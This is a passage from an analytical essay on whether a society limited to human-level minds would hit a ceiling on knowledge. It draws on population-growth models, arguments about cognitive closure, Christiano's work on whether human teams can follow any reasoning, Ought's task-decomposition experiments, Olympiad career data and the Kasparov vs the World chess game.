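Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains even when they leave out works without references. Longer reference lists are another problem, because they push scores down by giving later authors more chances to cite at least one of the references.

Fort and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on citations. It classifies a patent as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Patents for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food score highly. By this measure, US firms produced more breakthroughs per research dollar in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

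The decline in disruption is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and even if everyone accepted the decline, it would be weaker evidence of a ceiling. Scientists might displace less earlier work because more of it is correct. A society without a ceiling might also produce a steady number of highly disruptive works a year if it kept making major discoveries at a constant rate. It is worrying, though, that keeping the number steady took far more researchers.

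### When the number of researchers stops growing

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short online essay, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. It argues for optimism because growth has accelerated over most of history, which means the second effect has usually been stronger. But part of that improvement came from having more people searching, and the population can't grow forever.

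In the knowledge equation, the growth rate of knowledge settles at

growth rate = λ × (growth rate of the number of researchers) ÷ β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, knowledge grows by about 1.3% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, roughly the US rate since the 1930s. Lindsey points out that the US population grew by only a little over 1% a year over that period. The rest of the increase came from moving a larger share of workers into research, and that share can't exceed 100%. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, in line with population, knowledge would grow by 0.33% a year and take about 210 years to double. If the number of researchers stayed constant, the growth rate of knowledge would fall towards zero, but knowledge would still have no upper limit.

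A shrinking population is worse. Charles Jones notes that women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep a population constant without immigration. In the United Nations figures he used, from 2019, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If the population falls at a constant rate η (eta), and the number of people looking for ideas falls with it, knowledge approaches a limit of

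*A*₀ × (1 + β × *g* ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

where *g* is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. If knowledge is growing by 1% a year and the population is shrinking by 1% a year, the limit is about 60% above the present level with the first pair of values for λ and β, and about 90% above it with the second. Even if φ were 1, so that a constant population would have exponential growth, knowledge would stop at about 2.7 times its present level.

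This happens because the society runs out of researchers. A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever will supply only as much labour in total as the present population would supply in 100 years if it stayed the same size. That finite amount of labour produces a finite amount of knowledge, even though there are still undiscovered ideas that people could understand. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, since living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

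Jones also considers a society that can choose its birth rate. If it adopts the best policy early enough, both population and knowledge can grow indefinitely. But if it waits too long, even a planner acting in the whole society's interest may choose to let the population keep shrinking, so a temporary decline in births could have permanent effects.

The result depends on the decline lasting forever, which is doubtful for several reasons. Fertility could recover as societies change. Jones acknowledges that groups with many children may also become a larger share of the population, and mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women averaged more than seven children in recent decades. Lindsey suggests that treatments for ageing could lower the death rate and give people more time to raise children. Artificial wombs could make having children easier, though Lindsey finds the prospect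 of an industry that produces children dystopian.

Other remedies would increase research without more births. Many talented people never get the chance to become scientists, and Lindsey proposes a worldwide effort to find and educate them. Migration to the leading centres of research could also help. These measures can delay the end of growth but can't prevent it if the population keeps falling, because the supply of undiscovered talent shrinks with it.

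Lindsey's most hopeful remedy is AI that can do research, because a society could then manufacture researchers. The assumption of fixed cognition allows this as long as the AI systems reason no better than people. The number of researchers would then depend on computers and energy instead of births, so a fall in the human population would no longer stop progress. This would remove Jones's limit but not the slowdown, since progress would follow the same curve with a constant number of artificial researchers as with a constant number of human ones.

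## Whether there are things human minds can never understand

Adding researchers, human or artificial, can only speed up discoveries that minds like theirs can make. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living." Few people would say yes. A dog that thinks a million times faster may learn tricks sooner, but it will never understand prime numbers. If humans are limited in the same way, progress in a society of human-level minds has a hard ceiling.

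The argument from dogs to humans has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A dog can never grasp prime numbers, however fast it thinks and however long it lives.
2. Humans stand to some possible minds as dogs stand to humans.
3. There are therefore truths that humans can never grasp, however fast they think and however long they live.

The second premise is the weak one, because dogs and humans may differ in kind, not just in degree. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and humans like general-purpose computers. An adding machine that runs a thousand times faster can still only add, while even a slow computer can run any program if it has enough memory. If human evolution crossed such a threshold, we can't infer anything about our own limits from the dog's failure.

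Language looks like a threshold between human minds and those of other animals. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, notes that dogs seem to understand isolated words, while humans combine words into an unlimited range of meanings. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that humans have spread over the whole planet, while chimpanzees, with almost the same genes, are about as numerous as the people of Green Bay, Wisconsin. Hall thinks only a difference in kind could explain this. That difference doesn't mean human ability is unlimited, however. Wolfram observes that artificial neural networks passed a series of thresholds as they grew, so language may not be the last one.

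Vinge's example also compares a single animal with a whole civilisation. One person living alone for a thousand years would not discover relativity either. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A human society can avoid this by raising new people who start from what earlier people wrote down, so the relevant comparison is between a society of humans and a society of better minds.

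### Arguments for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, just as ultraviolet light is real although people can't see it.

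McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume believed human minds do. This mind could watch ice melt but could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the melting correctly. It might still notice that something needed explaining, and would then stay puzzled forever.

McGinn thinks humans can never understand how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain it, but people have only two ways to look for that property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals physical structures, and McGinn argues that explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. He concludes that neither method leads to the property that connects the brain to experience.

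McGinn also argues that a full theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of navigating by echoes would let us grasp what that experience is like. Humans can't grasp that, he reasons, so they can't understand the full theory either. This assumes that a theory of an experience has to convey what the experience is like. But a person born blind can learn how the eye and brain distinguish red from green without learning how red looks, and perhaps an explanation of consciousness could work the same way.

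McGinn grants that the long failure to explain consciousness is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The 17th-century philosopher John Locke made an earlier claim of closure, that the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they can't. According to Boudry and colleagues, Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits, since the brain is a biological organ. One possible mystery is how people constantly say new things that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them. Chomsky (2014) calls this ability the creative aspect of language use in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* raises the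 possibility that humans will never understand it.

It is hard to know which questions are mysteries. In a 1970s essay, Chomsky used the word for questions that remain as obscure as when people first asked them, and conceded that the classification was partly subjective. A question can stay obscure for centuries simply because nobody has had the right idea yet.

A more general argument starts from the fact that every finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, but with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner therefore has to favour some rules in advance, a preference that computer scientists call *inductive bias*. Hall explains that faster learning requires a stronger bias, which makes the learner less general. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that every finite mind's structure restricts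 what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor's argument also applies to a superintelligence, though its limits might differ from ours.

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) raises the more troubling possibility that there are questions we can't even conceive of, just as a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of any question. The mind in McGinn's example knows that it is puzzled, but a society with limits like the paramecium's could answer every question it was able to ask and believe that it had finished. In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert makes the same point about his dog, which presumably can't imagine that the can holding its food came from rocks.

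Wolpert observes that human science and mathematics consist of finite strings of symbols. Either reality happens to suit this form, or people notice only the parts of reality that do. Some mathematical objects don't fit it well. For example, there are more real numbers than finite programs, so most real numbers have digits that no program could print. But this would limit any mind that reasons in finite strings, not just a human one. Wolpert also asks whether writing and computers have given people any new kind of ability or only extended the ones they already had.

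Wolpert considers escaping this limit with a computer that investigates what its makers can't comprehend, but fixed cognition rules this out. His argument is hard to test, since nobody can give an example of a truth that people can't conceive. The lack of examples isn't evidence against the argument, because people would lack them whether or not such truths existed.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that automation cannot supply, he argued, then part of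 the world has no explanation, and he considers believing that equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

The second half of the dilemma is weak, because an explanation that only some minds can understand is still an explanation. Electrons aren't supernatural just because dogs can't understand them. Deutsch could answer that dogs don't explain anything, so they don't show that an explainer can have a limited range. He believes the general ability to explain arrives all at once.

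Charles Babbage's calculating machines illustrate what he means. Babbage designed his Difference Engine in the 19th century to print mathematical tables. He then realised that a modest change in design would turn this specialised machine into a universal one. If it read its instructions from punched cards and could control which card it read next, it could do far more than arithmetic.

Mathematicians have proved that universal computers are possible, but the claim that human minds can explain everything explicable is a conjecture. Nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove it. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes Deutsch as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", and reports that Rees still disagreed. The words "worth understanding" make Deutsch's claim easier to defend, since anything people never understand might turn out not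 to have been worth understanding.

Hall describes a mathematical result that helps answer the argument from inductive bias. Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This biases the method towards simplicity, but every program gets some weight, so the method eventually finds any regularity that a program can describe. A bias can therefore delay a discovery without ruling it out. However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and even rough versions can be extremely slow. No one knows whether human biases also give every idea some weight or exclude some ideas completely.

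### Twenty poodles

The theory of computation also provides a more direct argument for universality. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads symbols from a tape one at a time. For each symbol, a table of rules specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which rule applies next. Turing proved that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other if that machine's rules are written on its tape.

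Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, applied this result to minds:

1. A person of normal intelligence can do the work of a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. A universal Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical process can compute.
3. Brains and superintelligences are mechanical processes.
4. A person who is fast enough and has the right program can therefore do whatever a superintelligence does.

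The third step assumes that a computer could do everything human minds do, which the physicist Roger Penrose denies. Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough for a person to memorise, perhaps just a few facts about a neural network's layout and a simple learning rule.

Bostrom then proposed doing the same with dogs. Twenty poodles would spend a few months learning to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which would teach them the basic operations of a Turing machine. Their brains would then be copied into an enormous computer, where the dogs would run back and forth along a virtual tape and carry out the instructions written on it. Bored dogs would make mistakes, but they wouldn't all get bored at once, so the majority's response would count as the output. A dog that disagreed with the majority would get a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape would be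 either a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius.

The voting would work well if the poodles made their mistakes independently. If each poodle were wrong on one step in ten, more than half of the 20 would be wrong together less than once in a million steps. The poodles could then reliably produce works of genius without understanding anything about them.

Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that Bostrom assumed a superintelligent program exists, when the interesting question is how hard it would be to write one. Finney also objected that the intelligence would belong to the simulated mind and not to the dogs. This point came from critics of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The person doesn't understand the messages, but the critics say the whole system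 might.

In another reply, Sandberg (1997) agreed that the dogs would be no more intelligent than individual neurons. He distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence, so an uploaded dog would still have the qualitative intelligence of a dog after thousands of years.

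These objections defeat the computational argument that humans can understand everything. If people could understand whatever a superintelligent program understood just by following its rules, so could the poodles. Running such a program by hand would also break the condition that cognition stays fixed, even though people would be doing the computing.

Finney believed that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they worked. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on the hardest problems from Mensa's intelligence tests, though he worried about cheating. This would test only an individual, whereas a society with fixed cognition would keep the whole present range of human ability, including people like Einstein.

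### Executing, verifying, understanding and discovering

Part of the dispute comes from treating several abilities as one.

| Ability | Example | What limits people |
|---|---|---|
| Executing | Following a program's rules on paper | Time, paper and mistakes |
| Verifying | Checking each line of a formal proof | Time, and whether there is a way to check |
| Understanding | Seeing why a theorem is true and where else the idea applies | Disputed |
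| Discovering | Finding the theorem and its proof | The number of possibilities to try |

A person can carry out a procedure without understanding it, and the reverse is also possible. A young child can learn to apply the rules of formal logic to cards marked "true" and "false" without knowing what the exercise is for. Graham's number, which comes from a problem in geometry, has too many digits to write out in the observable universe, but mathematicians understand it well enough to know that its last digit is 7.

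Verifying a proof doesn't require much understanding either, since a simple program like Lean's kernel can do it. But not every claim comes with a proof. When a Go program recommends a surprising move, people may have no reason to trust it except that the program usually wins.

With unlimited time, a clerk with no mathematical insight could eventually find any theorem that has a proof in a chosen system. The clerk would write out every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one was a valid proof. But with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 strings that are 100 symbols long, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and most interesting proofs are much longer than 100 symbols.

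Given unlimited time and paper, human-level minds have no hard ceiling on the computations they can execute or the formal proofs they can find and verify. If cognitive closure exists, it limits what people can understand, and perhaps also what they can discover outside mathematics, where nobody has a list of all possible theories or a mechanical way to check them.

### Tools and metaphors

Boudry and colleagues make a similar distinction between having an accurate theory, which they call representational access, and having an intuitive grasp of it, which they call imaginative understanding. Mathematicians know that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one. Satellite navigation relies on the curvature of space-time, which physicists can't imagine as easily as a falling apple.

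This distinction is a problem for McGinn and Chomsky. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understood it. If humans are closed to the quantum world, then people can build a highly successful science of something they are closed to. If they aren't, then being baffled by consciousness is only weak evidence that people are closed to it. Either way, McGinn's sense of mystery doesn't rule out a successful theory of consciousness.

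Boudry and colleagues also object to judging human limits by what a single unaided brain can do. People can't see X-rays, but film can record them. Climate scientists need mathematics and computers to model the atmosphere, and a scientific community understands more than any one of its members.

Humans have come to understand curved space-time, even though their brains have changed little in the past 40,000 years. Alien anthropologists visiting Earth back then might have predicted that humans never would, because human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds.

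People can also extend their intuition through metaphors. Physics students first learn that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, then learn where this picture fails and replace it with a better one. Waves and vectors, which they know from other parts of physics, give them a feel for quantum states. Experts can often tell by intuition that a result is wrong before they find the error.

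One metaphor can build on another. The solar system was itself hard to understand until Newton compared an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired horizontally from a high mountain. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to be a slowdown, where each step takes more effort, rather than a hard ceiling.

Boudry and colleagues place the burden of proof on believers in cognitive closure, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, could help with a supposed mystery. This is a fair reply to McGinn's confidence, but it doesn't establish that the tools will always be good enough, and they accept that inquiry might one day end. The historical evidence is also one-sided, because ideas that people could never conceive would not appear in the history of science.

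A more specific worry concerns working memory, which holds the information a person is using at a given moment. Wolfram puts its capacity at five to seven items for adults. In 2005 Graeme Halford and three colleagues measured how many variables people could consider together by asking them to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five variables, participants did no better than chance. The graphs stayed in view, so having the information on paper did not remove the limit.

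People partly get around this limit by combining many details into one concept. Wolfram's example is the phrase "big cats", which lets people make one statement about lions, tigers and others. Scientists do something similar when they find a law that lets them predict how a system will behave without simulating every detail. Wolfram calls the places where such shortcuts exist pockets of reducibility, and suggests that a larger brain could keep more of them in mind at once.

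Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while current neural networks can form millions of internal concepts. Many of these concepts may have no wider use. People can work through a truth one piece at a time if it breaks down into pieces that fit in working memory. If some truths don't break down this way, people might be able to calculate with them but never understand them.

### Less efficient or less powerful

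Another middle position is that a superintelligence would be more efficient than humans but not more powerful, a distinction that comes from computer science. A Turing machine is more powerful than a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because its unlimited tape lets it check whether the brackets in a text match, however deeply they are nested. The machine with fixed memory can't do this at any speed. Two Turing machines may differ greatly in speed, but the slower one can solve every problem that the faster one can. On this view, human civilisation can solve the same problems as a superintelligence, but chimpanzees can't.

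The comparison is imperfect because real brains and computers have finite memories. People can add memory by writing on paper, but only until they run out of paper or time. Wolfram estimates that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. If imitating one second of its activity took just one pencil operation per connection, a person doing one operation a second would need about 3.2 million years. Eight billion people sharing the work perfectly could finish in three and a half hours, but none of them would know what the brain had been thinking.

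A problem that would take too long to solve can limit human minds as much as one they cannot understand. Suppose a better mind sees a shortcut that solves a problem in 100 steps, while humans have to try every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices, or about 10^30 combinations. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Humans would face a practical ceiling on this problem, even though they could describe it and would recognise the answer.

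*At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) argues that delay can make a problem unsolvable. A civilisation may have to solve some problems to preserve the conditions it needs to solve others. If it needs a million years to learn how to deflect an asteroid that will arrive in a thousand, the asteroid will destroy it before it finds the solution.

Humans could therefore be only less efficient and still be far behind. How far depends on how often they can find the shortcuts themselves, which can be partly answered by measuring how much greater ability helps.

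### Whether large teams can follow any reasoning

Teams might help with ideas too large for one person's working memory. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. He asks because some plans for supervising advanced AI systems depend on people being able to follow what those systems have worked out.

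In one idealised team, a person with a hard question can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can pass still smaller ones to further copies, so nobody has to keep the whole argument in mind. If each person asks ten others and this continues for six levels, the team has 1,111,111 members.

The poodles follow a program that already contains the intelligence, but the members of the team use their own judgement to divide up the questions and combine the answers. A successful team would therefore show what human-level minds can do together.

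Christiano calls the property he wants *ascription universality*. A question-answering team has it if, for any computer program, a large enough version of the team knows at least as much as the program does. Programs don't usually state their beliefs, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring them. For instance, if a chess program keeps giving up pawns to gain time, an observer might infer that it believes time is worth more than pawns.

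The team also has to be more trustworthy than the program. Suppose the team estimates a quantity at 30 and the program's behaviour implies an estimate of 50. If the team is more trustworthy, an observer who knows both figures expects the true value to be about 30. This has to hold for every quantity, even when the observer has further information about both sets of beliefs. Because the judgement depends on the observer, a team that lacks knowledge the observer has would not meet this requirement.

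No team of fixed size can know more than every possible program, because there is always a more complicated one. Christiano therefore lets the team's resources grow with the complexity of the program. Ideally, the team needs only slightly more resources than the program, just as a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine with a modest loss of speed.

The hard cases are programs that a computer has found by trial and error, which may work for reasons nobody knows. Suppose such a program derives its predictions from hidden assumptions. If the team can inspect the program, its members can follow the derivation, see that the assumptions would explain the program's past successes, and come to believe them.

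Now suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation may contain a lot of information about them, but only as the positions of atoms. To use it, the team has to translate facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano suggests searching through possible translations and keeping those that explain other things the team knows. That search could be enormous, and it succeeds only if people can state the right translation.

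Christiano offers this as a preliminary definition and does not prove that any team satisfies it. In its idealised form, he restricts what each person sees because he expects people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complicated inputs. It is still unknown whether large human teams are universal. If they are, a limit on individual understanding need not limit a society. But if some reasoning can't be divided into parts that one person can judge, a larger team won't help with it.

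### A minimum level of ability

In an earlier proposal, Christiano suggested defining an AI's goals as whatever a simulated person would decide on after thinking for a very long time with vast computing power. One reader worried that this would work only if the person was above some minimum level of intelligence. A village fool would fail, and it isn't obvious how to show that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. The same worry applies to a simulated group, since more time to reason won't help if the group starts below the minimum.

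Hall suspects that the average individual is just below the level needed for unlimited learning and that the scientific community is above it. Individuals die, forget and become set in their ways, while a community can try many approaches. Geologists long resisted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, but the field eventually accepted a revised version. Hall also asks whether a sped-up mind with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would keep improving itself.

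Hall bases the figure of 140 on an estimate of the IQ that research scientists need. But fewer than 1 person in 200 scores that high on a standard IQ scale, and he puts scientists and engineers at about 1% of the population, so many of them must score lower. His other evidence is that science has grown exponentially, but the number of scientists was growing too.

A minimum level of ability might exist partly because people make errors. If each step in an argument is 99% reliable and one mistake ruins the argument, an argument of 1,000 steps succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts. If three people work on each step separately and accept the majority's answer, it succeeds about 74% of the time. A group that corrects its mistakes can therefore reason much further than any of its members could alone. Without correction, the group's reasoning may get worse the longer it continues.

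Voting works this well only if people make different mistakes. If everyone finds the same false step convincing, a thousand voters are no better than one. The group then needs someone who can see the error and convince the others, or an experiment that exposes it. Humans have often corrected shared errors, such as the belief that the Earth stands still, but this doesn't guarantee that they can recognise every error they will make. A team of copies of one person is at particular risk, because all the copies have the same blind spots.

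## What better minds would add, and whether a society would do without them

Even if people can in principle understand everything, a better mind might discover in a week what would take human minds a million years. How much a society loses by never having such minds depends on how far more people or more time can make up for less ability. Most available measurements compare people with other people.

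### Mathematical talent and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Each country sends up to six students to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They calculated how later success varied with Olympiad score, after allowing for each participant's country and year.

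| Later achievement | Share of all participants | Change with each extra point | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | about 5% |
| Invitation to speak at the main world congress of mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 points | about 10% |
| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | 0.2% | +0.03 points | about 15% |

The score mattered more for rarer achievements. Each extra point also went with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. If that held over the whole scale, someone with a perfect score of 42 would have about three times as many publications and about six times as many citations as someone with zero.

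Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading universities. But at most four people win the Fields Medal every four years, so a mathematician who is only slightly better than the others can win it. The ratio therefore doesn't show that gold medallists discover fifty times as much, or that a society would need fifty very well-trained mathematicians to replace one of them. It also depends on very few people, since only about nine of the participants ever won a Fields Medal.

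Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate innate ability from practice. They acknowledge in their appendix that a high score may also help a career directly, by raising a student's confidence or helping the student get into a better university. But luck on the day makes the score an imprecise measure of talent, which would make talent's effect look smaller than it is.

The study also shows how much ability goes to waste. Participants from low-income countries published 34% less than participants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. If everyone from poorer countries had matched the rich-country rate, the whole group would have had about 10% more publications and 17% more citations. Many more talented teenagers never reach the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but 64% of the gold medallists. If other countries produced students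 of that standard at the same rate, the world would have more than four times as many, though this estimate is rough because each country can send only six contestants. A society with fixed cognition could therefore gain a lot by finding its ablest people, but this source of growth would run out once it had found them all.

The Olympiad can't measure minds beyond the human range, because the maximum score is 42 and the best teenagers already reach it. Nobody knows whether research output would keep rising at the same rate beyond that range.

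### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game on the internet against the World Team, which was open to anyone who wanted to vote on its moves. Kasparov made a move every 48 hours. Four experts aged 14 to 19 then published recommendations, and the team played whichever move received the most votes. The organiser, Microsoft (1999), counted more than 58,000 voters over four months. That figure may include some people twice because, according to Richard Bean's account of the match, voters later in the game only had to enter a valid email address.

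Many of the voters were weak players. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, according to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*. Such votes did little harm, because bad choices were scattered over many moves while sensible voters concentrated on the few that the experts had recommended.

An earlier crowd had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov, and Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the four experts, collected the best ideas from the public forum and from several grandmasters. She published them as a tree of possible moves, replies and refutations, so other people didn't have to study lines already shown to be bad. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

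The game's most admired move, the World's tenth, came from one player rather than the crowd. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) recall that Krush found it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. Strong players checked the idea and supported it, and it narrowly won the vote.

Kasparov said that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the game turned decisively in his favour only after move 51. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* reports that he later announced a forced checkmate after analysing the position with a computer. At move 62, 51% of the voters chose to resign. The following month, Peter Karrer completed an exhaustive computer search of one type of queen ending. Regan's *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* reports that the search found two wins for Kasparov's side that all the analysts had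 missed.

The game shows that a well-organised group with plenty of time can come close to matching a better individual. But the gap in ability was fairly small. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters who helped. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 350 points higher should score about 88% of the available points, and one rated 150 higher about 70%. Having a day or more for each move narrows the gap further, because everyone can try out moves on a board and look things up.

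The game was also an imperfect test of one mind against many, because both sides used computers, and Kasparov had advisers and could read the World's public discussions. The same commenter gave most of the credit to Krush and Khalifman, while Nielsen thinks many people made small contributions through Krush. Later games confirm that the number of players alone doesn't decide the result. The former champion Viswanathan Anand beat the World in 24 moves in 2024 (McShane, 2024), but in 2025 a crowd of more than 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen to a draw.

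All these opponents were human. Modern chess engines play far better than any person, so a match between an engine and a large crowd without computers would test more directly whether many people together can match superhuman ability.

### Problems split into small parts

Krush could see the whole game. The research organisation Ought studied whether people could solve problems when each saw only a small part of the problem, as in Christiano's idealised team.

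In the first experiments, groups of 7 to 10 people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on a small piece of a question. Ought (2018) found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours when split up among a group. Groups solved only a few of these questions in the hour available, but Ought was confident that groups could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice.

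*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a similar test with 103 programmers. Each had ten minutes to read the notes and code left by earlier participants, add something useful and hand over to the next person. The programmers attempted 40 mathematical puzzles and solved 4. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes and needing the whole ten minutes to read them.

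Solving four out of 40 puzzles is a better result than it sounds, because many of the puzzles received too little work for anyone to expect a solution. The programmers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced people are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

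Ought then asked people to judge answers instead of producing them, which is often easier. Checking a finished sudoku takes less work than solving one. In the version described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), two experts read a music review and gave different accounts of it, one honest and one deceptive. A judge who could read no more than 650 characters had to decide which expert to believe. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, another judge had to choose between the experts' answers and could ask further questions. If every judge asked six questions, the fifth level below the top would need 7,776 judges. One real case reached 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after two months it still had no answer.

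A later experiment used 49 claims about film reviews. An expert broke the case for each claim into steps supported by quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each participant judged single steps without seeing the other steps, and the group accepted a claim only if participants found every step likely. Ought (2020) reports that the group classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 55% when people saw a claim without evidence. The group rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the most favourable way of combining the judgements after seeing the results, and another reasonable method gave an accuracy of 55%.

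Some of the errors suggest a limit to which problems people can divide up. One reviewer called the activists in a film "kids" and "brats", and judges who saw only those quotations could easily think the characters were in high school. Hints throughout the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation contained enough of them. If understanding a problem depends on many scattered details, dividing it among more people may not help. Ought expected larger sets of steps to handle such cases better, but its experiments were too small to show whether they would.

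### Individual ability or many bottlenecks

These results fit into a wider disagreement about what limits progress. According to the *ability model*, the thinking power of individual minds mainly drives and limits progress. Bostrom supports this model in his essay by pointing out that every invention and theory has had to come from a human mind. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom call intelligence the bottleneck on a huge number of problems, including disease and education.

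According to the *many-bottlenecks model*, ability is one limit on progress, along with instruments, energy, materials, factories and institutions. Technology advances because people use each set of tools to make the next. Better minds would help until one of the others ran short, and progress would then continue at the pace that shortage allowed.

Technology has advanced enormously while brains have hardly changed, which seems to support the many-bottlenecks model. But a constant factor can still be the main limit, just as a pipe's width can limit the flow of water even if every past change in flow came from a change in pressure. Salamon and Bostrom instead compare species, pointing out that fairly small changes in the brain over a few million years gave our ancestors abstract thought and the ability to accumulate culture. This comparison supports the ability model, although those changes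 may have taken humans across a threshold that a species can cross only once.

Computers provide another test of the ability model. They have been far better than people at arithmetic since the middle of the 20th century, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. A supporter of the model can reply that arithmetic was never the scarce ability, and that progress depends more on choosing what to try.

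Each model probably fits some subjects better than others. Mathematics needs little equipment, so better minds could make a large difference there. Particle physicists may already have several good theories but no machine powerful enough to test them against each other. Better minds might get more out of the existing data or design a cheaper machine, but people would still have to build it.

### Whether a society would keep its minds fixed

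So far, fixed cognition has been an assumption. There is an argument that no advanced society would keep to it:

1. Minds better than human ones are possible.
2. A society close to its ceiling knows nearly everything that human-level minds can discover, including how to build better minds or become them.
3. Some of its members will use that knowledge.
4. The society will therefore pass the ceiling by changing its minds.

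In support of the first premise, Bostrom (2014) suggested in *Science AMA series*, a public Q&A on Reddit, that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were ideally suited to it. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, while a civilisation can develop in a few thousand years, so the first species intelligent enough to start one is likely to do so before it has evolved much further.

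However, if people had the necessary ability at least 40,000 years before they began to farm, they may have been somewhat above the minimum. This weakens Bostrom's point only slightly, because 40,000 years is less than 1% of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Salamon and Bostrom also consider it unlikely that humans are anywhere near the most intelligent beings possible.

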